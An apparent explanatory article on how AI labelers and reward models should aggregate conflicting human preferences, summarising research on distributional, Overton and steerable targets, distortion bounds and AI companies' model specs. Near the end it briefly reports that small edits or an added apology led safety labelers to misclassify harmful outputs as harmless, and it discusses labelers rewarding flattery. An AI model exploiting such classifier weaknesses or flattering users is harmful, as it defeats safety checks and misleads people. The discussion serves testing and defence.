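People's views are the same in every row. Giving each perspective equal weight can still be a deliberate choice, as in a legislature that gives every state the same number of seats. But then the list of perspectives needs as good a justification as the list of states, and a quickly written set of profiles rarely has one.

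Population weights require each person to belong to exactly one group. If the perspectives are "churchgoers" and "disabled people", the formula counts a disabled churchgoer twice and leaves out everyone who is neither. The developer could treat every combination of characteristics as a separate group, but ten yes/no characteristics produce up to 1,024 groups, most of them with hardly anyone in the data.

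### Averages, geometric means and the worst-off juror

Votes are one kind of judgment a juror can give. A juror can also report how much each response is worth, and a welfare function then turns the jurors' values into one score. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of these functions. With $u_i$ for the value that juror $i$ places on a response,

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

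At $\alpha = 0$, the function is the average of the jurors' values. At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula is undefined, the function is instead the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of all $n$ values. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, the function approaches the lowest value in the jury. A higher $\alpha$ therefore gives more weight to the jurors whom a response serves badly.

Suppose ten jurors judge the two responses. A is worth 0.9 to the seven supporters and 0.1 to the three opponents, while C is worth 0.6 to everyone.

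| Rule | A | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.66 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.47 | 0.60 | C |
| Worst-off juror | 0.10 | 0.60 | C |

The winner changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.37, so even mild concern for the opponents is enough to favor the even-handed response. Sorensen and colleagues also mention counting the jurors whose value passes a threshold, but the result depends on the threshold chosen. At 0.5, C satisfies all ten jurors and A satisfies seven, but at 0.65, A still satisfies seven and C satisfies none.

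All of this assumes that one juror's 0.6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful. If the opponents use lower numbers than the supporters, so that their true values are all 1.5 times what they reported, the average rises to 0.675 for A and 0.69 for C, and C wins. The geometric mean is safer, because multiplying one juror's values by a constant changes every response's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The worst-off rule is more vulnerable, because it depends on comparing jurors to find who is worst off.

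Sorensen and colleagues list other weaknesses. Majority rule permits a tyranny of the majority, while averaging gives fanatics too much influence unless the scale has a cap. If one opponent could report that C is worth 10, C's average would rise to 1.54 and no other juror's opinion of A would matter. Some philosophers also hold that certain values can't be traded off against each other, in which case no single score represents them.

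### What votes leave out

Now suppose that C improves and is worth 0.7 to every juror. C now has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.66. But seven jurors still value A more than C, so A still wins the vote 70 to 30, because votes record the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. A labeler that reproduced these votes perfectly would give the reward model the same training signal before and after the improvement.

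Real choices are less consistent, and the inconsistency carries some information about strength. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes pick C, whereas someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe each person by their own Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{person } i \text{ picks A over C}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(u_i(A)-u_i(C))}}$$

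The sharpness $s$ controls how reliably people choose the option they value more. At $s = 5$, a supporter who values A at 0.9 and C at 0.6 picks A 82% of the time.

They then ask how much average value a training method can lose by seeing only comparisons. Their measure, distortion, divides the best average value that any policy could achieve by the average value the trained policy delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean no loss. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

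$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses. The table applies both formulas to the ten jurors.

| Sharpness | A's share of votes, C worth 0.6 | A's share of votes, C worth 0.7 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 49% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 60% | 53% | 2.53 |
| 20 | 70% | 69% | 10.0 |
| No noise | 70% | 70% | No limit |

After the improvement, the vote moves to C, as the average does, if people choose very noisily, but it hardly moves if they choose reliably. So votes from careful annotators contain less information about strength of preference than votes from careless ones.

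A small example shows why more votes wouldn't help. Suppose $s = 5$, and a fifth of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison comes out almost exactly 50/50. The first response has an average value of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but no number of single votes can reveal which response is which.

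Methods differ in how close they come to the limit. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise votes, reaches it exactly, even when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. Ordinary RLHF does worse. If the policy doesn't have to stay close to its starting model, the distortion can be about $s$ when $s$ is large, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the square of the limit (6.4 at $s = 5$). If the policy does have to stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. This happens when people mostly compare responses with one that the policy can hardly ever produce, which makes the scores least accurate for the responses it has to choose between. The same problem affects leaderboards that rank models by fitting one set of scores to everybody's votes.

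These results are a good reason to prefer Nash learning for achieving a high average value, but not for representing minority positions, since it still picks A every time in the 70/30 population.

The direct remedy is to collect the strength of people's preferences. A developer can ask people for ratings, or ask each person several questions and keep the answers linked. The limit applies to one comparison per person, so it doesn't rule out more elaborate methods that use linked answers. A steered labeler can produce a rating as easily as a vote, but without human ratings to check it against, nobody would know whether the 0.1 it assigns to an opponent should be 0.4.

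### Several reward models in place of one

A developer can also use several reward models instead of a single score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models, each with its own ranking of the responses and its own weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that rank one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the running example, one model with a weight of 0.7 ranks the responses A, C, B, and another with a weight of 0.3 ranks them B, C, A. Together they match all three 70/30 splits exactly, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can do.

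The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model, then uses the policies in a way that suits the target. For the Overton target, the developer shows an answer from each policy or merges the answers. For the steerable target, the user chooses the policy that fits a stated preference. For the distributional target, the system picks a policy at random according to the weights. In this example, the system would argue for legalization in 70% of conversations and against it in 30%, no matter how strongly each policy is optimized for its own score.

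Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models is enough, since the number needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every vote share known, so they build sets one model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares. Each new model learns to predict the remaining error, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights.

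They tested sets of up to eight reward models, built on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets, one of which was scored by models instead of people. Sets of two to four already had a lower calibration error than the best possible single model that always sides with one response, and the gains leveled off at around six. This comparison somewhat favors the sets. On a pair with a 70/30 split, a model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.09, but reading an ordinary reward model's score gap as a probability could bring the error close to zero. The sets' real advantage is that each member has a coherent ranking for a policy to follow.

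The guarantee is also narrower than it looks, because it covers pairs and not favorites. Consider this set:

| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A, C, B |
| 0.3 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | C, B, A |

It also matches all three 70/30 splits exactly. Yet a developer who drew policies from it would get A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, and would never get B, even though 30% of the population likes B best. To find out which option people like best, Halpern and colleagues suggest collecting full rankings or asking people to pick the best of several responses.

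Their method for removing extreme reward models needs similar caution. It identifies outliers by how often a reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person, which measures how rare a view is rather than how unreasonable. If all the data concerned assisted dying and only 10% of people opposed it, the opponents' reward model would disagree with people 90% of the time, and a strict enough setting would delete it. In a dataset covering many topics, the reward model of a group that differed from the majority on assisted dying but on little else would not be deleted, because the measure averages over all prompts.

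The developer has to train and store a policy for each reward model, so compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of reward models. The method also needs several votes on each item. Halpern and colleagues doubt that it suits highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

### Giving each favorite its share

Kim and colleagues keep a single policy but make it proportional. For each response, their method finds the lowest vote share it gets against any rival. The share of people who have that response as their favorite can't be higher than this limit. In the running example, the limit is 0.7 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. The policy gives each response a probability in proportion to its limit. The limits add up to 1.3, so A gets 54%, and B and C get 23% each.

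Because the limits add up to 1.3, every group's favorite is guaranteed at least $1/1.3$, or 77%, of the group's share of the population. The opponents, for example, make up 30% of the population, and their favorite, B, appears 23% of the time. If A and B were the only candidates, the limits would add up to 1 and the match would be exact. With more candidates the guarantee can be much weaker. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee, for every population, that each group's favorite receives more than $2/M$ of the group's share, where $M$ is the number of candidates.

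The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. Opponents could falsely rank A above C, which would reduce C's limit to zero and raise B from 23% to 30%. They can't raise B above 30%, which is their true share.

No method can both give every group its share and always choose a response that beats every other response. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the policy gradually from one aim to the other. They tested it on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people. In its most proportional form, the policy gave every movie at least 49% of its fans' share, but people preferred its choices to random ones only 60% of the time. RLHF reached 78% but gave some movies none of their fans' share.

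Their results for language models are weaker. On a made-up task about favorite colors, their 3-billion-parameter model gave every group at least 9% of its share, compared with zero for a standard method. On 52,000 general prompts, where GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the responses, the lowest share rose from 38% to 50% for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 13% to 14% for groups that differed in expertise. Their method uses about as much computing power as RLHF.

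### Protecting the worst-off group

The worst-off rule can guide training directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) aims to maximize the lowest reward any group receives. If the groups are supporters and opponents, and B is worth 0.1 to supporters and 0.9 to opponents, the best policy always gives C, which is worth 0.6 to both. If C were worth only 0.4, an even mix of A and B would be better because it would average 0.5 for each group.

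Neither result depends on how many people each group contains. That fully protects minorities, but it gives a group with 1% of the population as much influence as one with 99%. Splitting a group into two with the same values doesn't change the outcome, so this rule avoids the fault of equal weights, but adding a fringe group with unusual values can change it greatly. Because small groups have little data, the group that looks worst off may only be the one whose reward the developer has estimated least accurately.

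In the paper's small-scale test, one group wanted responses with positive sentiment and another wanted concise ones, and the trained model wrote short, positive text. This shows that the method can find a response that satisfies both groups when one exists. The test is less informative about assisted dying, where A and B can't both be satisfied. Using the method also requires knowing or inferring which group each judgment came from, and having a separate reward for each group.

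### Different policies for different groups

A model with information about its user can give different people different mixes of responses. Serving A to supporters and B to opponents would yield 0.9 for every juror, better than any single response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion results to this case and allows the groups to overlap. Its algorithm keeps one mix of responses and one weight for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixes, and that user's single comparison updates all of them.

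With enough comparisons, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed mix for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favorite, the distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so it is ten times as large when the smallest group is 3% of the population as when it is 30%.

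The researchers tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and with ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5, using sixteen personas, gave to six answers to a science question. They turned the ratings into simulated votes and compared the distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers rated under personas |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
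| Untrained, even mix | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, training on everyone's votes raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-served group would have been better off with no training. The even mix did badly on the science question partly because two of the six answers were false. Both tests involve a few fixed responses, so they don't show how the algorithm would work when a language model writes its own responses. The approach also requires knowing which group a user belongs to when they ask a question, and on political questions it would tell people what their group already thinks.

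### A hybrid, step by step

The three targets can also be combined. Labelers steered to specified perspectives supply the judgments, a window of reasonable views filters out the unreasonable ones, and the rest are weighted by each perspective's share of the population. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using such a window to stop a distributional model from repeating harmful opinions. The full combination below is an untested design sketch.

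The developer begins by naming a population and dividing it into perspectives that don't overlap. Suppose 60% of people favor legalizing assisted dying so that dying patients can choose, 10% favor it because they consider disabled people's lives not worth living, and 30% oppose it. A survey that asked only whether people favor legalization would have put the 60% and the 10% together. In this step the developer makes two value choices: whose opinions count, and which differences deserve a separate perspective.

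Next, the developer checks against real members of each group that the labeler represents their perspective faithfully. The labeler then judges A against C from each perspective and gives its reasons. Choosing which question to ask the labeler is a value choice, because the same person can give opposite verdicts when asked "Which response do you agree with?" and "Which response should an assistant give?"

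The window then removes the judgment that rests on contempt for disabled people. Vetters have to decide that this reason is out of bounds, whether or not the verdict is. They also have to decide what to do with the judgment's 10% of the weight. If they count the judgment as an abstention, the label becomes 67/33 for A. If they count it as a tie, the label becomes 65/35.

Finally, the developer combines the remaining judgments. Keeping the 67/33 label preserves the proportions. With the ten jurors' values from the first example, the average still favors A, by 0.63 to 0.60, while the worst-off rule favors C. The developer is choosing between proportionality, total benefit and protection for the people a response serves worst. But the choice of window can determine the result in advance. If the vetters had excluded 20% of the population from the supporters' side instead of 10%, A and C would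 have tied on the average at 0.60, and any further exclusion would have put C ahead. A developer should therefore store each perspective's judgment, its weight and the reason for any exclusion alongside the combined score, so that others can recompute the label under a different rule.

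## Which target suits which labeling task

A developer who stores each perspective's judgment can later change the rule for combining these judgments, but still has to decide what the labeler should aim for. The right target depends on what the labeler judges and what the label is for. If a polling firm wants to know how people would judge response A against response C, 70/30 is the right label. But if a developer uses the same label to reward an assistant, the assistant will learn to argue for legal assisted dying.

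### What a label should measure

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines AI labelers using measurement theory, which social scientists use to connect abstract concepts with observations. A researcher starts with a broad concept, such as "a better response", narrows it to a precise definition, chooses a scoring procedure and collects scores. The scores are valid if they reflect the definition and reliable if repeating the procedure gives the same result. A labeler that prefers A to C in all of a hundred runs is reliable, but its scores may still not reflect the definition.

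Each target is a different definition of a better response. A labeler could accurately identify which response most adults prefer without showing which one covers more of the reasonable views. A developer who calls a labeler accurate should therefore say which definition they are using.

Chehbouni and colleagues also argue that agreement with human labels supports using AI labelers only if the human labels are themselves valid. Their example is SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency, defined as the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5. Later studies had AI judges score fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or compare two summaries, and some changed or omitted the definition. A correlation between answers to such different questions is hard to interpret. They also cite evidence that correlations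 can look artificially high when human raters are very uncertain, as they are likely to be on contested questions.

This position paper makes a good case for testing each labeler on the task and use the developer has in mind. It relies on other people's experiments, though, and many of its criticisms apply to human labels too. It doesn't show that developers should go back to human raters.

### Four uses of the same label

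If 70% of a population would answer A and 30% would answer C, a labeler used to simulate or survey that population should return those shares. A list of defensible verdicts would leave out the shares, and a labeler steered to one group would give only that group's answer. The main objection is that a model's forecast isn't a survey, so anyone who relies on it needs some human answers to check it against.

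The same label works badly as a reward for a general assistant, because a user who asks about assisted dying hasn't asked for the majority's opinion. Scoring by coverage suits this use better because it favors response C. Sorensen and colleagues add that the randomness of a frequency-matching model is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over the model's behavior.

For evaluation, Sorensen and colleagues recommend keeping each group's scores separate. An average can hide one group's loss. Suppose an old model's responses are worth 0.6 to both supporters and opponents of assisted dying, while a new model's are worth 0.8 to supporters and 0.4 to opponents. If 70% of the population are supporters, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.68, and a leaderboard based on it would show progress. But a new model is a Pareto improvement only if it is at least as good on every score and better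 on at least one, and this one is worse for opponents. Xu and colleagues suggest also reporting minority regret, which is how much a group loses compared with a model built for that group. If a model built for opponents would be worth 0.9 to them, their regret has grown from 0.3 to 0.5.

The evaluating labeler should also come from a different model family than the labeler used in training. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges inflated the scores of related models, and the closer the relation, the greater the inflation.

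Teams can also use labels to choose which items to send to human raters. For this, the reported shares can be wrong as long as they rank the contested items first. Suppose a labeler reports 99/1 on items people agree about and 90/10 on items that split 70/30. It is off by 20 points on every split item, which makes it a poor survey tool, but sorting by the reported minority share still puts all the split items at the top. A labeler that reported 70/30 for everything would be exactly right about the split items but couldn't distinguish them from the others. Reviewers should also see a random sample of the remaining items, because the labeler may have missed some disagreements.

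The overall split doesn't show who should review an item. Suppose two items each split 50/50 between answers A and C in a population of two equal groups. On one item, each group is evenly divided. On the other, everyone in one group picks A and everyone in the other picks C. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats low agreement between groups as a sign of disagreement about values. An item that divides the groups from each other needs reviewers from both, but clearer instructions may be enough when the disagreement is within each group.

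### Matters of taste and style

Frequency matching is poor at satisfying tastes. Suppose 60% of the people who ask a type of question want a 50-word answer and 40% want 350 words. The model can't distinguish the two groups without information about the user.

| What the model does | Share of users who get the length they want |
|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies at random | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% |
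| Always gives the short answer | 60% |
| Predicts each user's preference with 80% accuracy | 80% |
| Asks each user, or follows a stated preference | 100% |

The frequencies are still useful for choosing a default. Beyond that, the strongest case is for steering to the individual, because tastes differ legitimately and nobody else has to read the answer. But steering by predicted preferences beats the default only if the predictions are right more than 60% of the time. The weak results for simulating individual raters suggest that developers shouldn't assume this accuracy, and a stated preference is safer.

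Covering the range is useful less often in matters of taste. Someone writing a wedding toast may like having both a funny draft and a solemn one, but few people want both a short and a long version of every factual answer.

Steering on style can also affect content. A 50-word answer on assisted dying can hardly give the reasons for four different views, so a user who asks for brevity may lose the minority's argument without knowing it. Preference data can also misrepresent people's tastes. Xu and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons tend to favor assertive responses, and recommend collecting ratings and written comments as well. AI labelers often prefer longer text. A developer can test for this by giving the labeler a profile that asks for short answers, then showing it the same content at two lengths.

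### Moral and political questions

If the public is split 70–30 on whether it would be wrong to support a parent's request to die, and two sisters separately ask a model this about their father, a model that argues for each side in proportion to public opinion has a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of giving them opposite advice. Frequency matching would therefore build in inconsistency. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models already give confident but inconsistent moral advice, and that this advice affects people's judgments.

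On moral questions, population frequencies are most useful to someone who has to act for a public. A legislator may want to know how many voters would accept a narrow law. A forecast can help when no poll exists, but it shouldn't determine which arguments the legislator gets to read.

For a general assistant, covering the range of reasonable views is the most defensible target, because both sisters would get the main considerations and could discuss them. The objection that someone has to decide which views count as reasonable still stands. A more practical objection is that a person in distress may not want an orderly list of positions. A labeler that scores only coverage would miss this, so the developer should score tone and relevance separately.

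A specified perspective is the better target when the user or institution has already chosen one. Sorensen and colleagues observe that a given ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma that would divide a population. An expert in the framework can then check the label. If the perspective is that of a group, such as Catholics or doctors, the label should record the disagreement within the group.

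A committee that has to agree on a text may need a different target. Xu and colleagues cite a language model that helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by combining their written views into a shared statement. A suitable label would be how far each member endorses the statement. Endorsement would be a bad target for an assistant that explains the dispute to newcomers, since a statement everyone can sign may leave out the points they disagree on.

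### Harm and safety labels

People who build safety datasets have often treated disagreement among raters as noise, although groups differ in what they find unsafe. For the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) deliberately recruited a varied pool of people to rate the safety of chatbot conversations, so that researchers could analyze how ratings relate to demographics. Suppose, for example, that two messages are about a group that makes up 10% of a population.

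| | Group members who find it unsafe | Others who find it unsafe | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 80% | 15% | 21.5% |
| Message 2 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Both messages get the same distributional label and a majority label of "safe", even though most of the people message 1 is about find it unsafe. The overall share of people who find a message unsafe is useful for estimating how many users will complain, or for choosing a mild response such as a warning. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a message harms a particular group.

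A developer could instead flag any message that most members of an affected group find unsafe. Bao and colleagues' criterion for whose views should count includes groups whose welfare or rights the decision materially affects. Flagging messages this way protects small groups, but it gives each of them something close to a veto. It also requires many raters. Suppose a harmless message has a 15% chance of seeming unsafe to any one person, and a developer checks ten groups with a panel of five raters each. There is about a 24% chance that at least one panel will have an "unsafe" majority. With 25 raters per group, this would almost never happen.

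Listing both "safe" and "unsafe" as defensible honestly records the disagreement, but a platform still has to show the message or hide it. That decision needs a written policy, so the label it uses has to be steerable, with the policy as the specified perspective. In practice, many human safety labels are already of this kind. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that models learn, while managers and clients often choose which values take priority. "Does this break the policy?" and "Do you find this unsafe?" are different questions, and a dataset should state which one the raters answered. A policy can repeat its author's blind spots at scale, so the developer should keep the separate group ratings next to the verdict.

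The safety verdict also shouldn't simply be added to the other scores. If one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety and another scores 0.5 for both, the dangerous one ranks higher, with a total of 1.1 against 1.0. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend applying hard limits before comparing anything else.

Choosing the right target doesn't help if the labeler is easy to fool. Chehbouni and colleagues cite one study in which small changes led safety labelers to misclassify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless, and another in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could have the same effect. Developers should run the apology test, which takes an afternoon, before debating whose view of safety the labels represent. Still, a good reason to use AI labelers for this work is that they can spare people from reading disturbing material all day.

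### Underspecified prompts

A user asks whether her mother can have an assisted death, but doesn't say where her mother lives. Raters may disagree about the best answer only because they assume different countries, not because they disagree morally. The frequencies that matter here are how often people who send this prompt mean each country, which votes on responses don't measure.

Suppose 85% of these users mean the country where the service operates, so answering for that country will be wrong 15% of the time. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as the delay from a clarifying question, the model should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 10%, so it should ask here. If only 3% of users meant another country, it should answer and state its assumption.

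Covering every reading of a question works when there are two or three, but a list of two hundred national laws would be too long to be useful. Steering answers toward one country's law works when a hospital has specified its country in advance, though it would give the wrong answer to someone asking about a mother who lives abroad.

Bao and colleagues argue that the usual evaluations penalize models for asking questions, because a judge who scores a single response tends to see a question as less helpful than a fluent answer. They wrote 91 synthetic prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information, and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. Some responses looked careful but skipped a necessary question about authorization, and others gave a precise date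 without settling the definition it depended on. The researchers built this small set to illustrate their argument, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

They also propose an order for handling difficulties that arise together. In their example, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick board briefing about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. The model should first apply privacy constraints, then find out who has authorized the briefing and what leaked, and only then address the different interests of patients, the board and the contractor. This order seems sensible because weighting perspectives can't supply a missing fact.

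A simple test is to show the labeler the same two responses under two prompts, one that includes the detail and one that omits it. The labeler should prefer the response that asks a clarifying question only when the detail is missing.

### Settled facts on which the public is split

Suppose a country's law requires patients to request assisted dying themselves, but 40% of its citizens believe that relatives can do so for them. A perfectly accurate distributional labeler would assign 60% to a correct statement of the law and 40% to a false one. A policy that matched those shares would misstate the law in four conversations out of ten. Majority labels would train the policy to state the law correctly, but only because most people know it. If 60% of citizens held the mistaken belief, majority labels would train the policy to misstate the law every time.

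Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. A developer should rely on agreement only where verification isn't possible, since a large majority can be wrong. If a question can be answered from a statute, the labeler should check the statute, and none of the three targets should supply the reward.

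The 60/40 label is still useful to a health ministry planning a leaflet, which needs to know how common the misunderstanding is. A labeler steered to answer as a misinformed citizen would could also help predict which explanation will confuse people. Its predictions would be accurate even when they favored the false statement, so they would be a terrible reward signal for training.

Many claims mix facts and values. "Legalization has put pressure on disabled patients, so parliament should repeal it" contains a claim about what happened and a judgment about what to do. A developer can label the factual claim by the evidence and the judgment by coverage of the range of reasonable views. This is harder when the evidence is incomplete, because someone has to decide whether the factual dispute is settled, and people may contest that decision.

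Chehbouni and colleagues list favoring majority opinions as a known bias of AI labelers. A developer can test for it by giving the labeler a false claim to judge, then adding a sentence to the prompt that says most people believe the claim, which shouldn't change the verdict.

### Arguments for and against each target

The main argument for matching frequencies is that it takes the standard out of the developer's hands. Anyone can repeat a survey to check whether 70% of people favor legalization, which isn't possible with a vetting committee's intuition. But this advantage depends on openness that developers rarely offer. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, after 2022, major model developers had virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training. A frequency is of little use as a public standard if readers don't know which group it came from. Developers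 also choose the population and word the question, although they could easily publish both.

The usual objection to using population frequencies as the target is that a view's popularity isn't a reason to accept it. A defender of frequencies can appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, but it offers little support on moral questions. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is probably right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time, but if each is right only 49% of the time, that falls to 26%. The theorem also requires a correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one. It requires independent voters too, and people often get their opinions from the same families, churches and newspapers. On factual questions, there is usually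 better evidence than a vote.

A majority can also wrong a minority, and counting everyone's opinion equally ignores how much each person has at stake. Sorensen and colleagues cite a critic who calls standard preference training "preference-based utilitarianism". Frequency matching partly avoids that criticism because it represents minority views in proportion to how many people hold them, but it still gives a disabled person's objection to an assisted-dying law the same weight as the opinion of someone the law will never affect. These are strong objections to using frequencies to decide what a model should tell people, but they hardly apply to using frequencies to find out what people think.

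Covering the range of views informs readers and leaves the decision to them. Sorensen and colleagues claim that this may be fairer than giving one view, but not that it is completely neutral. Complete neutrality would be harder to defend, since any response has to put some view first and describe each one in somebody's terms.

The argument fails when a model has to act. Suppose a patient lives where assisted dying is legal and asks for help writing a letter to her doctor to request it. If the model sets out both sides of the debate but doesn't write the letter, it has declined to help. A labeler who decides that the model should help can also record the reasons for refusing, as courts do when they publish dissents. Reviewers can then see the disagreement, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing the verdict.

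The case for specified perspectives depends on users choosing them openly. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that users can't steer away from its default values is of little use to people who don't share them. Critics worry about fragmentation, in which supporters and opponents of assisted dying each consult an assistant that argues their own side. But people already choose newspapers and churches whose point of view they know, so the existence of perspectives can't be the whole problem. The objection is much stronger when a model infers a user's perspective without telling her, because she may mistake its agreement for independent support.

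Flattery is the same danger within a single conversation. To test for it, a developer can have the labeler score the same response for two user profiles with opposing politics. The style scores may differ, but the factual accuracy score should stay the same. If the accuracy score changes, the labeler is rewarding agreement with the user that nobody asked for.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

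In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists two relevant principles from the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. Models should assume an objective point of view, and they should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both were user-level principles, which a user can override. Together they come closest to an Overton default with steering on request. A general question about assisted dying calls for something like response C, while a request for the best case against legalization calls for B.

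OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announces that the rules have been reorganized around five values: models should follow what people actually intend, avoid causing harm, be open and truthful, help people make their own decisions, and show care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI warns against models that optimize for immediate approval or privately decide what someone "really" wants. The first warning counts against labels that reward flattery, and the second against steering by a profile that the user hasn't seen. When a request is ambiguous, by his account, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can and ask when necessary. An earlier update, described in OpenAI's *Model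 Release Notes* for August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for settled facts.

OpenAI's new rules set out how its models should behave, so labels based on them won't fully describe current behavior. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the rules.

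Anthropic relies more on a description of character. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and describe the document as crucial to training. The company's published aims on politics are more specific. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has rewarded Claude for responses that fit traits such as discussing political topics as objectively and fairly as possible, and avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) promises comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers on political topics. Comprehensiveness suggests the Overton target, and accuracy limits it to views that don't contradict settled facts.

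Anthropic's instructions also contain a steerable element. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, asked it to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means stating an opposing view as well as its supporters would. The best judges of whether Claude has done so are people who hold the view, or a labeler that has proved to represent their views accurately.

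In Anthropic's own evaluation of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Such scores depend on how the grader defines even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a second grader, GPT-5, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but didn't engage with the request. Even-handedness also differs from coverage, because a model that writes equally good one-sided essays for both camps is even-handed even though neither essay covers the range of reasonable views.

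None of these rules requires a model to voice opinions in proportion to their popularity. They imply that a response should usually cover the range of views, while the labeler judges it from one specified perspective, the company's written policy. OpenAI, for instance, describes a grader that checks responses against its Model Spec using a short rubric. But companies write these policies partly for their own benefit. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A bland answer could serve that goal while leaving out a minority's argument, so outsiders have reason to check coverage for themselves.

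### Choosing a target and checking it

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each task. Where a task has two uses, the developer may need two labels.

| Task | Suitable target | Main risk | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying or simulating a population | Distributional | The training votes came from the wrong people | Compare each group's predicted shares with new human votes |
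| Choosing items for human review | Distributional, but only the ranking has to be right | The labeler misses some disagreements | Send reviewers a random sample of the other items |
| Taste and style | Steerable, with the most common preference as default | The labeler rewards length or assertiveness | Compare the same content at two lengths |
| Moral and political questions, general assistant | Overton | The window or the response omits a view | Ask people who hold each view whether the response presents it |
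| Moral and political questions, chosen framework or institution | Steerable | The labeler applies a stereotype | Have members or experts label the same items |
| Harm and safety | Steerable to a written policy, with group ratings stored | The average hides harm to a small group | Report ratings by group, and add an apology to unsafe items |
| Underspecified prompts | Overton across a few readings, otherwise a question | The labeler penalizes necessary questions | Add the missing detail and see whether the preference changes |
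| Settled facts | None of the three; verify the answer | A popular error earns a reward | Tell the labeler that most people believe the false claim |
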